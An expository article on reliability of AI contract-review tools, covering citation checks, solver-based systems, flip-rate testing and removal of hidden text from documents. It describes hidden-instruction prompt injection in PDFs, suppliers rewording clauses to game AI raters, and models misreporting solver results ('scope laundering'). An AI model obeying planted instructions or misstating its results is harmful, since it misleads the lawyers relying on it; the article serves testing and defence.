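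Newer models mostly quote accurately, but a genuine quotation may still not fully support the claim it accompanies. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 questions from medical guidelines and support each claim with a quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%. Most of the other quotations gave partial support, and a second search of the same guidelines found enough text to raise Opus 5's figure from 37.1% to 85.1%. The guidelines therefore supported most of its claims well, but the model had quoted too little of the relevant text.

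The equivalent for the contract would be a memo stating that the cap covers all claims, including data breaches, but quoting only the sentence about three months' fees. The quotation would pass the software's check, but someone would still have to notice that it does not mention data breaches.

### LexGuard, the strict version

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, go further and take the final decision away from the language model. They built a system called LexGuard for Chinese criminal law. Before any case arrives, a language model translates each statute into a formal condition:

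article guard ∧ clause guard ⇒ penalty range

The article guard defines which kinds of people, conduct and harm the statute covers. The clause guard adds details such as intent, amounts and exceptions. If both hold, the sentence must fall within the range. The system checks that each rule is well formed and not contradictory, then tests it on cases with known outcomes.

Two language-model agents then read the case, one as prosecutor and one as defence lawyer. Each lists the facts that help its side, links them to passages in the text and proposes statutes that might apply. The system matches these facts to the conditions and leaves out everything else. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, tests which statutes apply. If the agents' facts conflict, the solver identifies the clash and the system goes back to the text.

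A contract version might rate a clause red if it limits the supplier's liability for direct losses to less than six months' fees. The rule does not include market practice or the Restatement, so two clauses that differ only in references to them must get the same rating, provided the agents extract the same facts from both.

The paper's worked example shows why that proviso matters, because the solver reasoned correctly from wrong facts. A man sold two grams of methamphetamine, and the solver correctly worked down from the most severe rule to the one for small amounts, which has a maximum of three years. According to the judgment as printed in the paper, police arrested him, but both agents recorded that he gave himself up, so the solver applied the rule that reduces punishment for voluntary surrender. It also treated him as a repeat offender, although the text mentions only administrative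 detentions and compulsory drug treatment, not an earlier conviction.

To test resistance to framing, Chen and colleagues appended misleading material to cases, such as an invented authority or an order to reach a particular verdict. They also changed material facts to see whether the predicted statutes changed correctly. All four methods used GPT-5.2, and the figures are percentages:

| Method | Correct answers lost after misleading text | Correct both before and after | Prediction unchanged | Score after a material change |
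|---|---|---|---|---|
| LexGuard | 49.9 | 15.7 | 26.0 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 56.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 | 74.3 |
| With a legal reasoning prompt | 54.2 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 75.0 |
| With worked examples | 53.6 | 2.4 | 7.4 | 73.6 |

LexGuard did better on both invariance and change alignment, so its stability did not come from ignoring the facts. Prompting GPT-5.2 to identify the rule, match the facts to each element and rule out similar statutes barely helped. Together with Brown and colleagues' result, this suggests that asking a model for reasons offers little protection unless something outside the model acts on them.

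LexGuard still did poorly in absolute terms, though, with its prediction changing about three times in four. This is a harsher test than a red or green rating, because a prediction is a whole set of statutes and any difference counts as a change. The first column also rests on very few cases. In the breakdown by type of attack, LexGuard had only two to four exactly correct answers to lose in each group. For invented authorities in one dataset, it went from about four correct answers to two. The breakdown is also inconsistent with the summary, since no group had more than 11.4% correct before the attack, yet the figure in the summary is 15.7% both before and after.

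The results on paraphrase are even more limited. LexGuard scored 83.2% on 65 cases with changed expressions, about the same as on several other kinds of change. But in 41.5% of those cases the correct statutes changed as well, and the paper gives no matching figure for GPT-5.2 alone. A flip rate for pure rewording can't be calculated from these results.

Chinese criminal statutes also suit a solver better than many contracts do, because they often set thresholds such as ten grams. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that LexGuard cannot yet handle case law or deliberately open standards, and contracts contain many terms like "reasonable efforts" and "material breach". A liability cap is one of the easier clauses to formalise. Each case takes about ten model calls and 107 seconds and costs about eight cents, which is tolerable. If a contract clause cost the same, 40 clauses would come to a little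 over three dollars.

### Turning contract language into logic

In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) tested the translation step on real confidentiality agreements. They gave five models a passage from a contract and a statement about it. The passage *entails* the statement if the statement must be true whenever the passage is. It *contradicts* the statement if the two cannot both be true. Otherwise the answer is neutral. Each model translated both texts into logic and wrote code for Z3, the solver that LexGuard also uses.

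The solver reached the right answer 74.5% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6's translations, 60.3% with GPT-OSS-120B's, 48.3% with Qwen2.5-72B's, 45.3% with DeepSeek-V3.2's and 42.1% with Llama-3.1-8B's. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 48%, better than DeepSeek or Llama. After three repair attempts, 28.7% of Llama's programs were still unusable, while all of Sonnet's worked. Several of these models are old or small, and current ones probably translate better.

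The models also added assumptions that were not in the contract, which is more worrying than broken code because it is less obvious. One clause required a party to return materials on request, and the translation added permissions and obligations that continued after the agreement ended. A solver processes an invented premise the same way as a real one, so the resulting proof looks just as rigorous.

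Wang and colleagues also asked the models to classify the statements by running the solver on their translations. The models often gave a definite answer where the solver returned neutral when the researchers ran it. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". Its rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, though Qwen's rate was 28.6% with unusable programs excluded. A review tool should therefore run the solver as separate software and never accept a model's account of the result.

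However, strictness can reduce accuracy. When the models judged the formal versions themselves, all five were more accurate than the solver, and Sonnet reached 83.0%. The solver often returned neutral because ordinary legal reading depends on unwritten assumptions. Relabelling 400 examples by strict logic changed 89 of them to neutral. One passage allowed the recipient to use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". Strictly, this does not guarantee that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state any.

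Wang and colleagues propose using this gap. The solver would find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle the answer, and the lawyer would decide whether to accept them. For the cap, the tool might report that the limit is 30,000 if "fees paid" includes invoices the customer has received but not yet paid, and less if it does not. That is a much better use of a lawyer's time than a general warning that the clause may be ambiguous. Wang and colleagues have not yet tested the idea with lawyers.

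### Whether the stated reason decided the verdict

A tool could rate a clause green because it sounds standard, then find a quotation to justify the rating. The quotation would be genuine, but the rating would still have depended on the market-practice phrase. A tool's reasoning is faithful if its stated reasons are the ones that determined its verdict. If the reasoning isn't faithful, requiring better reasons may improve the memo without improving the rating.

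Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *CITED BUT NOT CONSULTED*, tested whether a model reasons from the legal authority it names. They kept the text the same and changed the authority in the question. In one example, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent. The model first decides whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and then whether it violates Article 3, which prohibits torture. If the model reasons from the article it names, its verdict should often change.

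Seven open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, were tested on human rights cases, American court decisions and contracts. They were prompted to reason step by step and cite the authority they relied on. They cited the right authority in 66.7% to 100% of answers, depending on the task.

The contract test used six of the models and 30 agreements from ContractNLI. For each agreement, the model judged whether the agreement required notice when the law compels a party to disclose confidential information, and then whether it banned soliciting the other side's people. The models cited the relevant clause in 70% to 100% of answers, but their verdicts changed between the two questions in only 43.3% to 50.0% of cases.

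That result proves little by itself, because an agreement may contain both obligations or neither, and then the verdict should stay the same. In the 12 agreements where the right answers differed, a perfect model would change its verdict every time. These models did so in 50.0% to 66.7% of cases.

The samples are very small. Some answers were unusable, which left 10 to 12 agreements per model. The 66.7% result is eight out of twelve, and its standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 90%.

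Ordinary mistakes could also explain most of the shortfall. When two yes-or-no questions have different right answers, a model's verdict changes between them if it gets both right or both wrong. Suppose a model reads the clauses but answers each question correctly only 75% of the time. If its errors are independent, its verdict changes in 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of cases. The models' overall accuracy on the contract test was between 57.7% and 76.7%, so rates of change of 50.0% to 66.7% are about what one would expect from models that read the clauses but often make mistakes.

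Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Changing the authority also changes the question, and they could not fully separate the two effects. In the human rights cases, two of five models changed their verdicts more often for a made-up authority with no legal standing than for the real alternative. Rewording the question without changing its meaning changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts. The contract test used one pair of clauses and a single random seed. The prompt also told the models to name an authority, so the results do not show what they would cite unprompted.

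In another test, the researchers replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and left the rest of the excerpt unchanged. The models' answers changed in at most 21.7% of cases. The paper counts this as low dependence on the authority, though the surrounding text may have contained everything the models needed. The result is mildly encouraging for contract review, because a tool should not change its rating because of a famous name.

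So the study gives good reason not to treat a named clause as proof that the verdict rests on it, but it is much weaker evidence that models ignore the clauses they name.

### Cues that the reasons leave out

There is better evidence that a cue can change a verdict without appearing in the explanation. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose the better of two texts and briefly explain their choice. Labels gave each text's supposed author or date, and the researchers swapped the labels without changing the texts. They used 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of creative texts.

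On the factual answers, swapping the labels "expert" and "unknown source" changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 18 percentage points, but GPT-4o never mentioned the labels in its explanations. In creative writing, labelling texts as recent or old shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points, and it never mentioned those labels either. Labels for the author's gender made almost no difference.

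Mentioning a cue is not reliable evidence of its influence either. On the factual answers, the author's ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen3-235B's explanations, but the label shifted the model's choices by only three points. It appeared in 25% of Gemma 3's explanations and did not shift that model's choices at all. A supplier's claim about market practice may have no effect on a rating even if the review memo discusses it, or may determine the rating without being mentioned. Removing the claim and running the tool again would show whether it affected the rating.

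These models are now old, none of the tasks was legal, and the prompt asked for a brief explanation, which left little room to list every influence. The judges could also give any reason. A tool that must quote operative text and calculate a sum has less freedom, but no one has tested whether this reduces the influence of cues it doesn't mention.

### What a checkable reason is good for

A defender of this approach can accept that the stated reasons may not have caused the verdict. Mathematicians often guess a result long before they can prove it, and this doesn't make the proof less valid. Similarly, the customer doesn't need to know how the model arrived at a red rating. If the contract contains the quoted words and they limit recovery to 30,000, the warning is sound.

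When a model's reasons must quote the contract, a lawyer can reject an invented clause because it isn't in the contract, and correct a wrong figure by comparing it with the quotation. Yadav and Gurugubelli found that two models with almost the same overall error rate, about 52%, made different kinds of errors. Of GPT-5.2's content errors, 21.0% involved a condition that the contract did not contain, while 23.7% of Qwen3-32B's involved a condition that the model had left out. Checking against the text works well for the first kind of error, because the reader can see that the condition isn't there. If the model leaves out an exception, the memo contains no claim about it for the reader to check.

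The reply is also weaker when every reason is true but the selection is slanted. A tool might rate the clause green on the grounds that the cap applies equally to both sides, the wording is clear and the supplier remains liable for fraud. All three statements could pass a check while the customer still faces a loss of 370,000. The procedure therefore has to fix the questions in advance and always require the sum. If the client has a playbook, the sum settles the rating. Without one, someone still has to weigh a low cap against a low price, and a confident phrase about market practice can influence that judgment without any record of its effect.

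Incomplete quotation makes this worse. Before training, the small model used by Nayakanti and colleagues usually quoted relevant text, and human annotators had also marked 83% of the passages it cited. But it found only 35% of the passages they had marked, and about 41% after training. The missing passages could easily include an important exception.

### Clauses that the tool never flags

The most serious gap is a clause left out of the memo, because the lawyer then has no reason to check for it. In *LegalHalluLens*, the four models missed between 4.5% (Gemini 3 Flash) and 18.0% (Llama 3.3 70B) of the clauses in the contracts. Llama missed 52.8% of numeric clauses, but it had the highest overall accuracy, 89.0%, because it was the least likely to report clauses that weren't there.

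Having agents debate each other doesn't solve this. Yadav and Gurugubelli built a debate in which one agent challenged each finding, another defended it with exact quotations and a third searched the contract independently. On 120 contracts, the debate cut invented clauses from 524 to 287, but clauses with wrong content only went from 642 to 641, and the share of missed clauses fell only from 15.8% to 14.4%. Yadav and Gurugubelli suggest that the debate rarely corrected content because the challenger had the same expectations as the model it was challenging.

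Closed questions help somewhat if the tool reports an answer to every one of them for every contract. The memo then includes findings such as "No limit on liability found", which the lawyer can question. The tool should also give reasons for its green ratings. If it explains only its red flags, the lawyer sees no reasons when a surface cue has misled it into giving a green rating. Reporting all this makes the memo longer, and a lawyer with an hour may not read it all.

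An answer of "none found" has no quotation to verify, but ordinary software can search the contract for words such as "liability", "exceed" and "in no event" and send any match back for review. The search is crude, but a reassuring tone doesn't affect it. It still covers only topics that someone thought to include. If the supplier's draft contains an unusual term that the playbook doesn't cover, the review has no question about it, and neither the quotation check nor the solver applies.

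## The case for testing the tool with reworded clauses

Checking a tool's stated reasons can't help with a clause the tool leaves out, but testing its verdict can. Suppose a company gives its tool two copies of a contract that differ only in a sentence about market practice. If the tool's memos reliably flag the liability cap for one copy and omit it for the other, the sentence changed the outcome, whatever reasons the tool gave.

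Supporters of this defence argue that a company should measure how well its own tool resists surface cues, before relying on it and again after every update. Published flip rates vary too widely for a company to infer its own rate from someone else's study. Besides the model, a review tool includes the vendor's instructions, the client's playbook and the software that extracts the text, and a change to any of these could affect how the tool responds to wording.

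### Testing from the outside

In behavioural or black-box testing, software engineers test a program by what it does, without looking at its code. This is often done, but the tester may not know the right output. Metamorphic testing can still find errors in that case, because it checks how two outputs relate to each other. For example, a tester may not know how many flights a search should return, but adding a price limit should never increase the number.

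In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to language software. Their method, CheckList, includes invariance tests, where a change to the text should not affect the output, and directional tests, where a change should shift the output in a known direction. They tested commercial services that classify text as positive or negative. Swapping place names in tweets about airlines changed Google's classification in 20.8% of cases. Adding an insult such as "You are lame" made its rating noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases.

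Those services are now very old, so the percentages are only of historical interest. A more lasting result is that a team responsible for one commercial product used CheckList to find new faults in it, even though the team had already tested it extensively.

The approach suits contract review because a customer can use it without access to the model's internals. The company's lawyers can also see that a reassuring sentence changed the rating even if they disagree about whether a three-month cap deserves yellow or red.

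### Invariance and change alignment

Chen and colleagues, who built LexGuard, give formulas for both kinds of test. Let f be the tool, x a clause and τ a change to it. Then f(x) is the verdict on the original clause and f(τ(x)) the verdict on the changed one.

Invariance, over legally irrelevant changes: Inv(f) = E[1{f(τ(x)) = f(x)}]

Change alignment, over legally material changes: Align(f) = E[1{f(τ(x)) ≠ f(x)}]

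The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all the pairs. If a tool keeps its rating on 186 of 200 irrelevant changes, its invariance is 93% and its flip rate is the remaining 7%.

A company needs both the invariance score and the change alignment score, because a vendor could improve invariance by making the tool less responsive to everything. A tool that rates every clause "acceptable" scores 100% on invariance and zero on change alignment.

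The formula for change alignment counts any change of verdict as a success, even one in the wrong direction. If a cap falls from seven months' fees to three and the tool's rating moves from yellow to green, the tool still gets full credit. A tool that picked one of four risk levels at random would score 75% but give the right new rating only 25% of the time.

So the company has to check separately that the new verdict is correct. Chen and colleagues do this by scoring how often the predicted statutes exactly match the right ones after a material change. GPT-5.2 alone scored 69.1% and LexGuard 77.0%, both several points below their change alignment scores. An appendix to the paper describes change alignment differently, as an average score for the new prediction, so the published figures may not follow the formula.

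It is safer to count a pair as a success only if the tool rates both versions of the clause correctly. If the test checks only the verdict on the changed version, and every material change makes the clause worse, a tool that marks everything red will pass every pair with a material change.

### A benchmark of planted flaws

*Better Call CLAUSE* covers the half of such a test that concerns material changes. Its benchmark contains more than 7,500 contracts altered from CUAD and ContractNLI, with about 24,000 planted flaws. A flaw can be an ambiguity, a missing term, a misused term, a broken structure or cross-reference, or a direct inconsistency. Each of these five types has two forms, one that conflicts with another part of the contract and one that conflicts with outside law.

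A Gemini model planted the flaws, and a second round of Gemini prompts, supplied with legal references or related clauses, filtered out the weak ones. Three specialists in language technology then reviewed a sample and accepted 98.58% of it. The size of that sample is unclear, because the paper gives it as both a quarter of the dataset and 13,275 flaws, which would be more than half. More seriously, the one legal expert involved confirmed only that the ten categories were realistic, and the paper reports no check of the individual flaws by a lawyer.

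In the simplest task, four models saw original and altered contracts and had to say whether there was any discrepancy. No model exceeded 56% accuracy in any category. On the CUAD contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash generally had the best F1 score, at about 64%, because it caught about 92% of the altered contracts. But its precision was only about 49%, and the figures imply that it also flagged roughly 95% of the unaltered ones. Answering "yes" every time would have given an F1 score of about 66%. A tool that flags nearly every contract is as useless to a lawyer deciding what to read as one that rates everything "acceptable".

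The models also had to locate the flaws and explain them. Two AI judges mostly scored the explanations about 4 out of 5 for clarity but between 1.4 and 2.6 for completeness. When a flaw conflicted with outside law, the models named the right law less than 14% of the time. Adding a worked example to the prompt reduced missed flaws but increased false alarms.

The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones probably do better. *Better Call CLAUSE* warns against treating a strong score as proof that a tool is ready for use. Every alteration in the benchmark is supposed to matter, so a company has to add its own harmless rewordings to measure invariance.

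### Building a test for the liability cap

Clear cases rarely flip, so the company should mostly choose clauses near the playbook's limits. If the playbook's fallback is six months' fees, caps of five and seven months are good candidates. The company should also include clauses where the playbook gives no number, such as a duty to use "reasonable efforts", because wording probably matters more there. A sample of routine clauses is useful too, since a test of only close calls would overstate the everyday flip rate.

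The lawyers then write several versions of each clause. A persuasive version makes the clause sound safer, a hostile version makes it sound worse, and a twin changes one term that matters. For a cap of five months' fees, the set might look like this:

| Version | Wording | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "The Supplier's total liability shall not exceed the fees paid in the five months before the claim." | Red |
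| Persuasive | The same, followed by "This limit reflects accepted market practice." | Red |
| Hostile | The same as the plain version, followed by "This limit is unusually strict." | Red |
| Twin | The plain version with "seven months" instead of "five months" | Yellow |

A twin can also combine a material change with a surface cue. For example, the lawyers might reduce a plain cap from seven months to five and add the market-practice sentence. The rating should move from yellow to red. If it stays yellow, the tool has missed a real deterioration, and the company can test the five-month cap in plain wording to see whether the tool rates that red. Each version should be placed at the same point in a full contract, because Brown and colleagues found that a cue's influence depended on its position.

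Next, a lawyer who didn't write the versions should confirm that the plain, persuasive and hostile ones have the same legal effect, which is sometimes open to dispute. Automated checks aren't a good substitute. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement in Two Released Paper Acceptance Predictors* (2026) examines software that predicts whether conferences will accept scientific papers. One of its authors inspected 20 edits that had passed automated checks and judged six invalid. The sample is so small that the true share could be anywhere from 12% to 54%, and there was no second rater. The same author inspected 30 edits that one AI checker had accepted and another had rejected, and judged 13 invalid. Disagreement between two checkers is therefore a useful sign that a rewrite needs a closer look, although both can make the same mistake.

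Rewrites that change a clause's meaning can inflate the tool's measured flip rate. If 14 of 200 supposedly equivalent versions change the deal, a perfect tool could change its rating on all 14 and appear to have a flip rate of 7%.

The last part of the protocol is to run identical text more than once. Suppose a tool rates a borderline clause red nine times out of ten and yellow otherwise. Two runs on the same text will then disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. Without measuring this baseline, the company might attribute rating changes to a market-practice phrase when they would have happened anyway.

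### Rewriting in opposite directions

A study of AI peer review shows why the hostile versions are useful, even though no supplier would try to make its own clause look bad. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite 120 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, which gave 4,200 manuscripts including the originals. In most of the rewrites, the model changed one feature of the presentation and was told to preserve the methods and results. For example, one version would claim novelty confidently and its counterpart cautiously. Five AI reviewers, including GPT-5.5, then scored the manuscripts on a scale up to 10.

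Confident claims of novelty raised scores by 0.19 points on average, and cautious ones lowered them by 0.35. Emphasising the evidence raised scores by 0.29, and playing it down lowered them by 0.30. Fancier or simpler vocabulary made almost no difference. The share of reviews that reached 6, the threshold for an acceptable score, was 12 percentage points higher for confident claims than for cautious ones, and 13 points higher when the manuscript emphasised its evidence.

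The opposite versions help because rewriting alone can change a score. Manuscripts rewritten to emphasize their contributions gained 0.19 points, but those rewritten to play them down also gained 0.05, so only the difference of about 0.14 reflects the direction of the change.

Comparing confident and cautious rewrites also guards against being misled by the choice of test cases. If the original scores are all just above a threshold, they can only cross it downwards, and some will do so on any second reading. Li and colleagues looked at papers that had originally scored 6 or 7, under the stricter of two sets of reviewing instructions. Scores fell below 6 for 20.2% of the rewrites that claimed novelty more confidently and 46.5% of the cautious ones, so confidence helped a good deal. Without the cautious rewrites for comparison, the 20.2% would have suggested that confidence hurts.

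If a company chose its test clauses because the tool had once marked them red, some would turn yellow on the next run without any rewording. Its lawyers should therefore choose clauses by how far they are from the playbook's limit, and compare the persuasive versions with both the hostile and the plain ones.

The stricter instructions asked for concrete evidence and told the reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. These instructions lowered the average score by 1.36 points but did not consistently reduce the effect of rewriting. A vendor that responds to a poor test result by making its tool harsher may get more red flags without making the tool less sensitive to wording, so the company should repeat the test after the instructions change too.

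Results for one model may also be a poor guide to another. The five reviewers broadly agreed on which papers were better, but hardly agreed on which gained most from rewriting, with correlations close to zero. Random variation probably explains part of this disagreement, because each reviewer normally read each manuscript only once. Still, the disagreement supports testing the tool a company actually uses.

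The study's automated checks covered things like citations, labels and equations, but the rewriting models could rephrase tables and descriptions of results, so some of the measured effect may come from changes in content. This weakness matters more for contracts than for scientific papers, because even a one-word change to a contract, such as replacing "shall" with "may", can remove an obligation.

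The study cost about $29,000 in model fees, including roughly 20 cents for each of the 42,396 completed reviews. A company testing a few hundred clauses would spend far less on model fees, and its main cost would be the lawyers' time.

### How much 200 pairs can show

Suppose a company tests 200 different clauses, each in a plain and a persuasive version, and the tool's rating changes on 14 of them. The flip rate is 14 ÷ 200 = 7%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula for the standard error of such a rate, √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the rate and n is the number of pairs. Here it is 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the rate, from about 3.5% to 10.5%. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for small percentages, gives about 4% to 11%.

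The simple standard error formula fails when there are no flips, because it gives zero and so implies certainty. It is better to estimate how high the true rate could be. A tool with a true flip rate of 3% would produce no flips in 100 independent pairs about 4.8% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). So zero flips in 100 pairs is still compatible with a rate of about 3%, or 30 changed ratings in every 1,000 such clauses.

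Now suppose the company also runs the plain version twice, and the rating changes on 8 of the 200 clauses. The persuasive wording then adds only 3 percentage points to a baseline of 4%. The interval for this difference runs from about −1.5 to 7.5 points, so random variation could explain all of it.

The direction of the changes is more informative. If the wording had no effect, a change towards a safer rating would be as likely as a change towards a riskier one, so seven changes in each direction would look like noise. But suppose 12 of the 14 changes were towards a safer rating. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance only 1.3% of the time, so the company would have good evidence that the persuasive wording works.

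In a simplified example, Miller calculates that running each question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and running it four times reduces it by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. After a few repeats, adding clauses is better than repeating them more. Miller also advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, just to steady the results. A company should test the tool with the settings it uses in practice.

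### Why ten rewrites of one clause are not ten tests

All of these intervals assume that the pairs are independent. That is reasonable for 200 different clauses, but not for 20 clauses with ten rewrites each, because the ten results for one clause mostly repeat the same information. For example, if a cap of five months' fees is very close to the tool's threshold, many of its ten rewrites may flip together, whereas none will flip for a cap of one week's fees if it is nowhere near the threshold.

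Miller measured how much this matters on real tests of Anthropic's models. The closest parallel is a set of 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points, while grouping the ten translations of each problem gave 1.62, almost twice as much. In a reading test with many questions about each passage, grouping the questions by passage made the standard error about three times as large.

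If rewrites of a clause were as closely related as those translations, 14 flips in 200 pairs would give a 95% interval for the flip rate of below 1% to about 14%. The company could hardly tell a very good tool from a poor one. For the same number of pairs, the company learns more from testing 100 clauses with two rewrites each than 20 clauses with ten each.

The standard remedy is to resample whole clauses. A program draws 20 clauses at random from the 20 in the test, allowing repeats, and keeps all ten rewrites for each clause drawn. It calculates the flip rate, repeats the whole process thousands of times, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the same approach for paraphrased questions, and cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.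 *evalci* (2026), a standalone software library, can do the calculation, so a company doesn't need its own statistician for this step.

### Testing again after an update

When the vendor changes the model, the company should run the old and new versions on the same clauses and compare the results clause by clause. Miller recommends this kind of paired comparison because some questions are hard for every model, and comparing results question by question removes much of that shared variation. In one of his examples, it reduces the variance of the difference between the models' scores by a third.

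A small test will catch only large changes. If the flip rate rises from 7% to 20%, about 100 independent pairs per version give an 80% chance of detecting the rise, by a standard calculation that ignores the benefit of pairing. Detecting a rise from 7% to 10% with the same reliability would take about 1,350 pairs per version. A company with 200 pairs can therefore detect a serious deterioration, but it can't show that an update made no difference.

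It helps to decide in advance what result would be unacceptable. *A Calibrated Instrument* fixes its limits before the test. It also compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero, and includes changes that should produce an effect. In a contract test, the repeated plain clauses provide the zero-difference comparison, and the twins are the changes that should produce an effect. If the tool's ratings don't change in response to the twins, a low flip rate on the other versions isn't reassuring.

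### An opponent who adapts

The main objection to this defence is that a supplier doesn't have to use the wording in the test. The company might show that its tool ignores "accepted market practice", but the next draft could use a phrase that nobody tested. A supplier with access to the same commercial tool could try several versions in private and send the one with the best rating. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers learned which changes of style raised a particular AI judge's scores without changing the meaning.

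An average flip rate understates this threat. Suppose each rewording of a borderline clause has an independent 7% chance of changing the rating. Someone who tries ten has a 52% chance (1 − 0.93¹⁰) of finding at least one that works. Real rewordings aren't independent, so the figure will be higher for some clauses and close to zero for others. To measure the risk from a supplier who is trying to beat the tool, the company should report the share of clauses for which *any* version got a safer rating. It should also report the average, which is a better guide to the risk from drafters who copy a stock phrase in good faith.

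Li and colleagues found that when Opus 4.8 improved the presentation of the papers three times, the share of acceptable scores under the strict instructions rose from 31.5% to 48.4%, with most of the increase in the first two rounds. When GPT-5.5 did the rewriting, the share rose only to 34.6%. A company that uses a single model to write its test versions could therefore get a falsely reassuring result. It should use more than one model or, better, ask people to write some of the versions.

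Surprisingly, rewriting a paper in response to an AI review worked no better on average than rewriting it a second time without feedback. This is only mildly reassuring, because there was just one round of feedback, usually from a different model than the one that gave the final score. A supplier who could query the customer's tool repeatedly would have much better information.

Supporters of testing reply that the test doesn't have to stay fixed. The company can write new versions for every round and withhold some clauses from the vendor and the staff who adjust the tool's instructions. If the flip rate is 3% on the familiar clauses and 12% on the new ones, somebody has probably tuned the tool to the test. *Better Call CLAUSE* takes a similar precaution by releasing its data only to people who explain their research purpose. The company can also have an employee spend a day trying to get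 a bad clause past the tool, and add whatever works to the next round.

New tests work well against a tool that has learned the old one, but only partly against a determined supplier, because they still contain only the wording that the testers thought of. Zero flips in 100 pairs limits the flip rate to about 3%, but only for phrases like those in the test.

A company can go further and test the clause it has actually received. The tool rates the supplier's wording, then rates a plain restatement of the same clause, and sends the clause to a lawyer if the ratings differ. This test applies to any wording the supplier chose, even if nobody anticipated it. However, no lawyer has confirmed in advance that the restatement has the same legal effect, so a difference should prompt only a closer reading. The test will also cause some unnecessary referrals. If the tool gives different ratings to identical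 clauses 4% of the time, a contract with 40 clauses will produce one or two, which most lawyers could probably tolerate.

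## The case for cleaning the document before the AI reads it

A test covers only the wording that somebody thought of, and the supplier can write something else. Cleaning the document first avoids this problem. If a phrase about market practice is removed before the rating model reads the document, it can't influence the rating, even if nobody at the company has seen that phrase before.

Let c be the cleaning step, f the model that rates clauses, and x and x′ two versions of a clause that differ only in a surface cue. If c(x) = c(x′), then f(c(x)) and f(c(x′)) are ratings of the same text and can differ only through the tool's ordinary random variation. This holds for any model, including future ones, whereas a flip rate describes only the model that the company tested. But the cleaning step has to remove every cue and keep everything that matters, which is hard.

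Supporters also borrow a rule from computer security, which is to treat anything from outside as untrusted input. In his article for Kancelaria Skarbiec, Nogacki recommends this for the other side's documents. The rule doesn't require anyone to suspect the supplier of bad faith.

### Finding text that people can't see

Hidden text is the easiest thing to clean out. A lawyer can copy all the text from the PDF and paste it into a plain text editor, where white or tiny letters look like any others. In *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, an article for Brazilian lawyers, Sagin recommends doing this before giving an opponent's document to an AI tool. Pasting the text takes a few seconds, but in a long contract the lawyer still has to notice one extra sentence among hundreds.

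*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a program that automatically compares the text in a file with what is visible on the page. For each block of text, the program makes an image of the part of the page where the block sits, then runs optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of letters back into text. It flags as hidden any words in the file that OCR can't find in the image. This works whether the author hid the words with colour, size, an object placed on top or a position off the page. The program found the hidden text in all 26 documents made to test it, and its false positive rate was about 0.092%, or one false alarm in roughly 1,100 documents.

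To save time, PhantomLint runs OCR only on text that resembles an order to an AI system, which by default means text similar to one of ten typical phrases. A hidden sentence that merely describes the liability cap as normal might not resemble any of them, so a contract checker based on PhantomLint should run OCR on the whole document.

The cleaning step should also compare the file's text with the visible page in both directions. PhantomLint looks for words that are in the file but not on the page. Contracts need the reverse check too, because if the supplier inserts a clause as a picture, a person can read it but a tool that receives only the extracted text will never rate it.

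The check also has to examine the same text that the review tool will receive. Murray notes that one common extraction program skips text on a PDF layer that is switched off, while ChatGPT still receives it. A company that inspected its files with that program could approve a file whose hidden text still reached the model. PhantomLint can check Word files after they are converted to PDF, but the conversion may drop comments or text marked as hidden, so the review tool should also read the converted PDF instead of the original.

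Timing also matters because many systems reduce a PDF to plain text before running a safety filter. This removes the colour, size and position of the letters, so the filter can't distinguish white text from black. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) tested how this loss affects detection on 29,322 one-page PDFs, a third of which contained hidden instructions. A detector that used both the file's structure and its text reached an F1 score of 0.960. PromptGuard, which received only the extracted text, had low recall. A simpler text-only model got perfect scores but failed checks for whether it had learned accidental features of the test files.

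The best detector was wrong 4.1% of the time when tested on equal numbers of injected files and closely matched clean ones. If it wrongly flagged clean contracts at that rate, a company that received 1,000 of them a year would investigate about 41 needlessly. Thienpreecha and Subramanian warn that their results do not show broad robustness on real files.

Neither study included contracts. A scanned contract often has an invisible text layer that makes it searchable, and a draft under negotiation may be full of comments and tracked changes. A rule that treated all invisible text as an attack would flag every such scan. Comparing the invisible text with the visible page works better, because the words match. Comments and metadata, such as the author's name and the file's history, can be left out of the model's input by default. A person should still read the comments, since one of them may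 record a concession. If the check finds a hidden command, Sagin advises keeping the original file unconverted as evidence.

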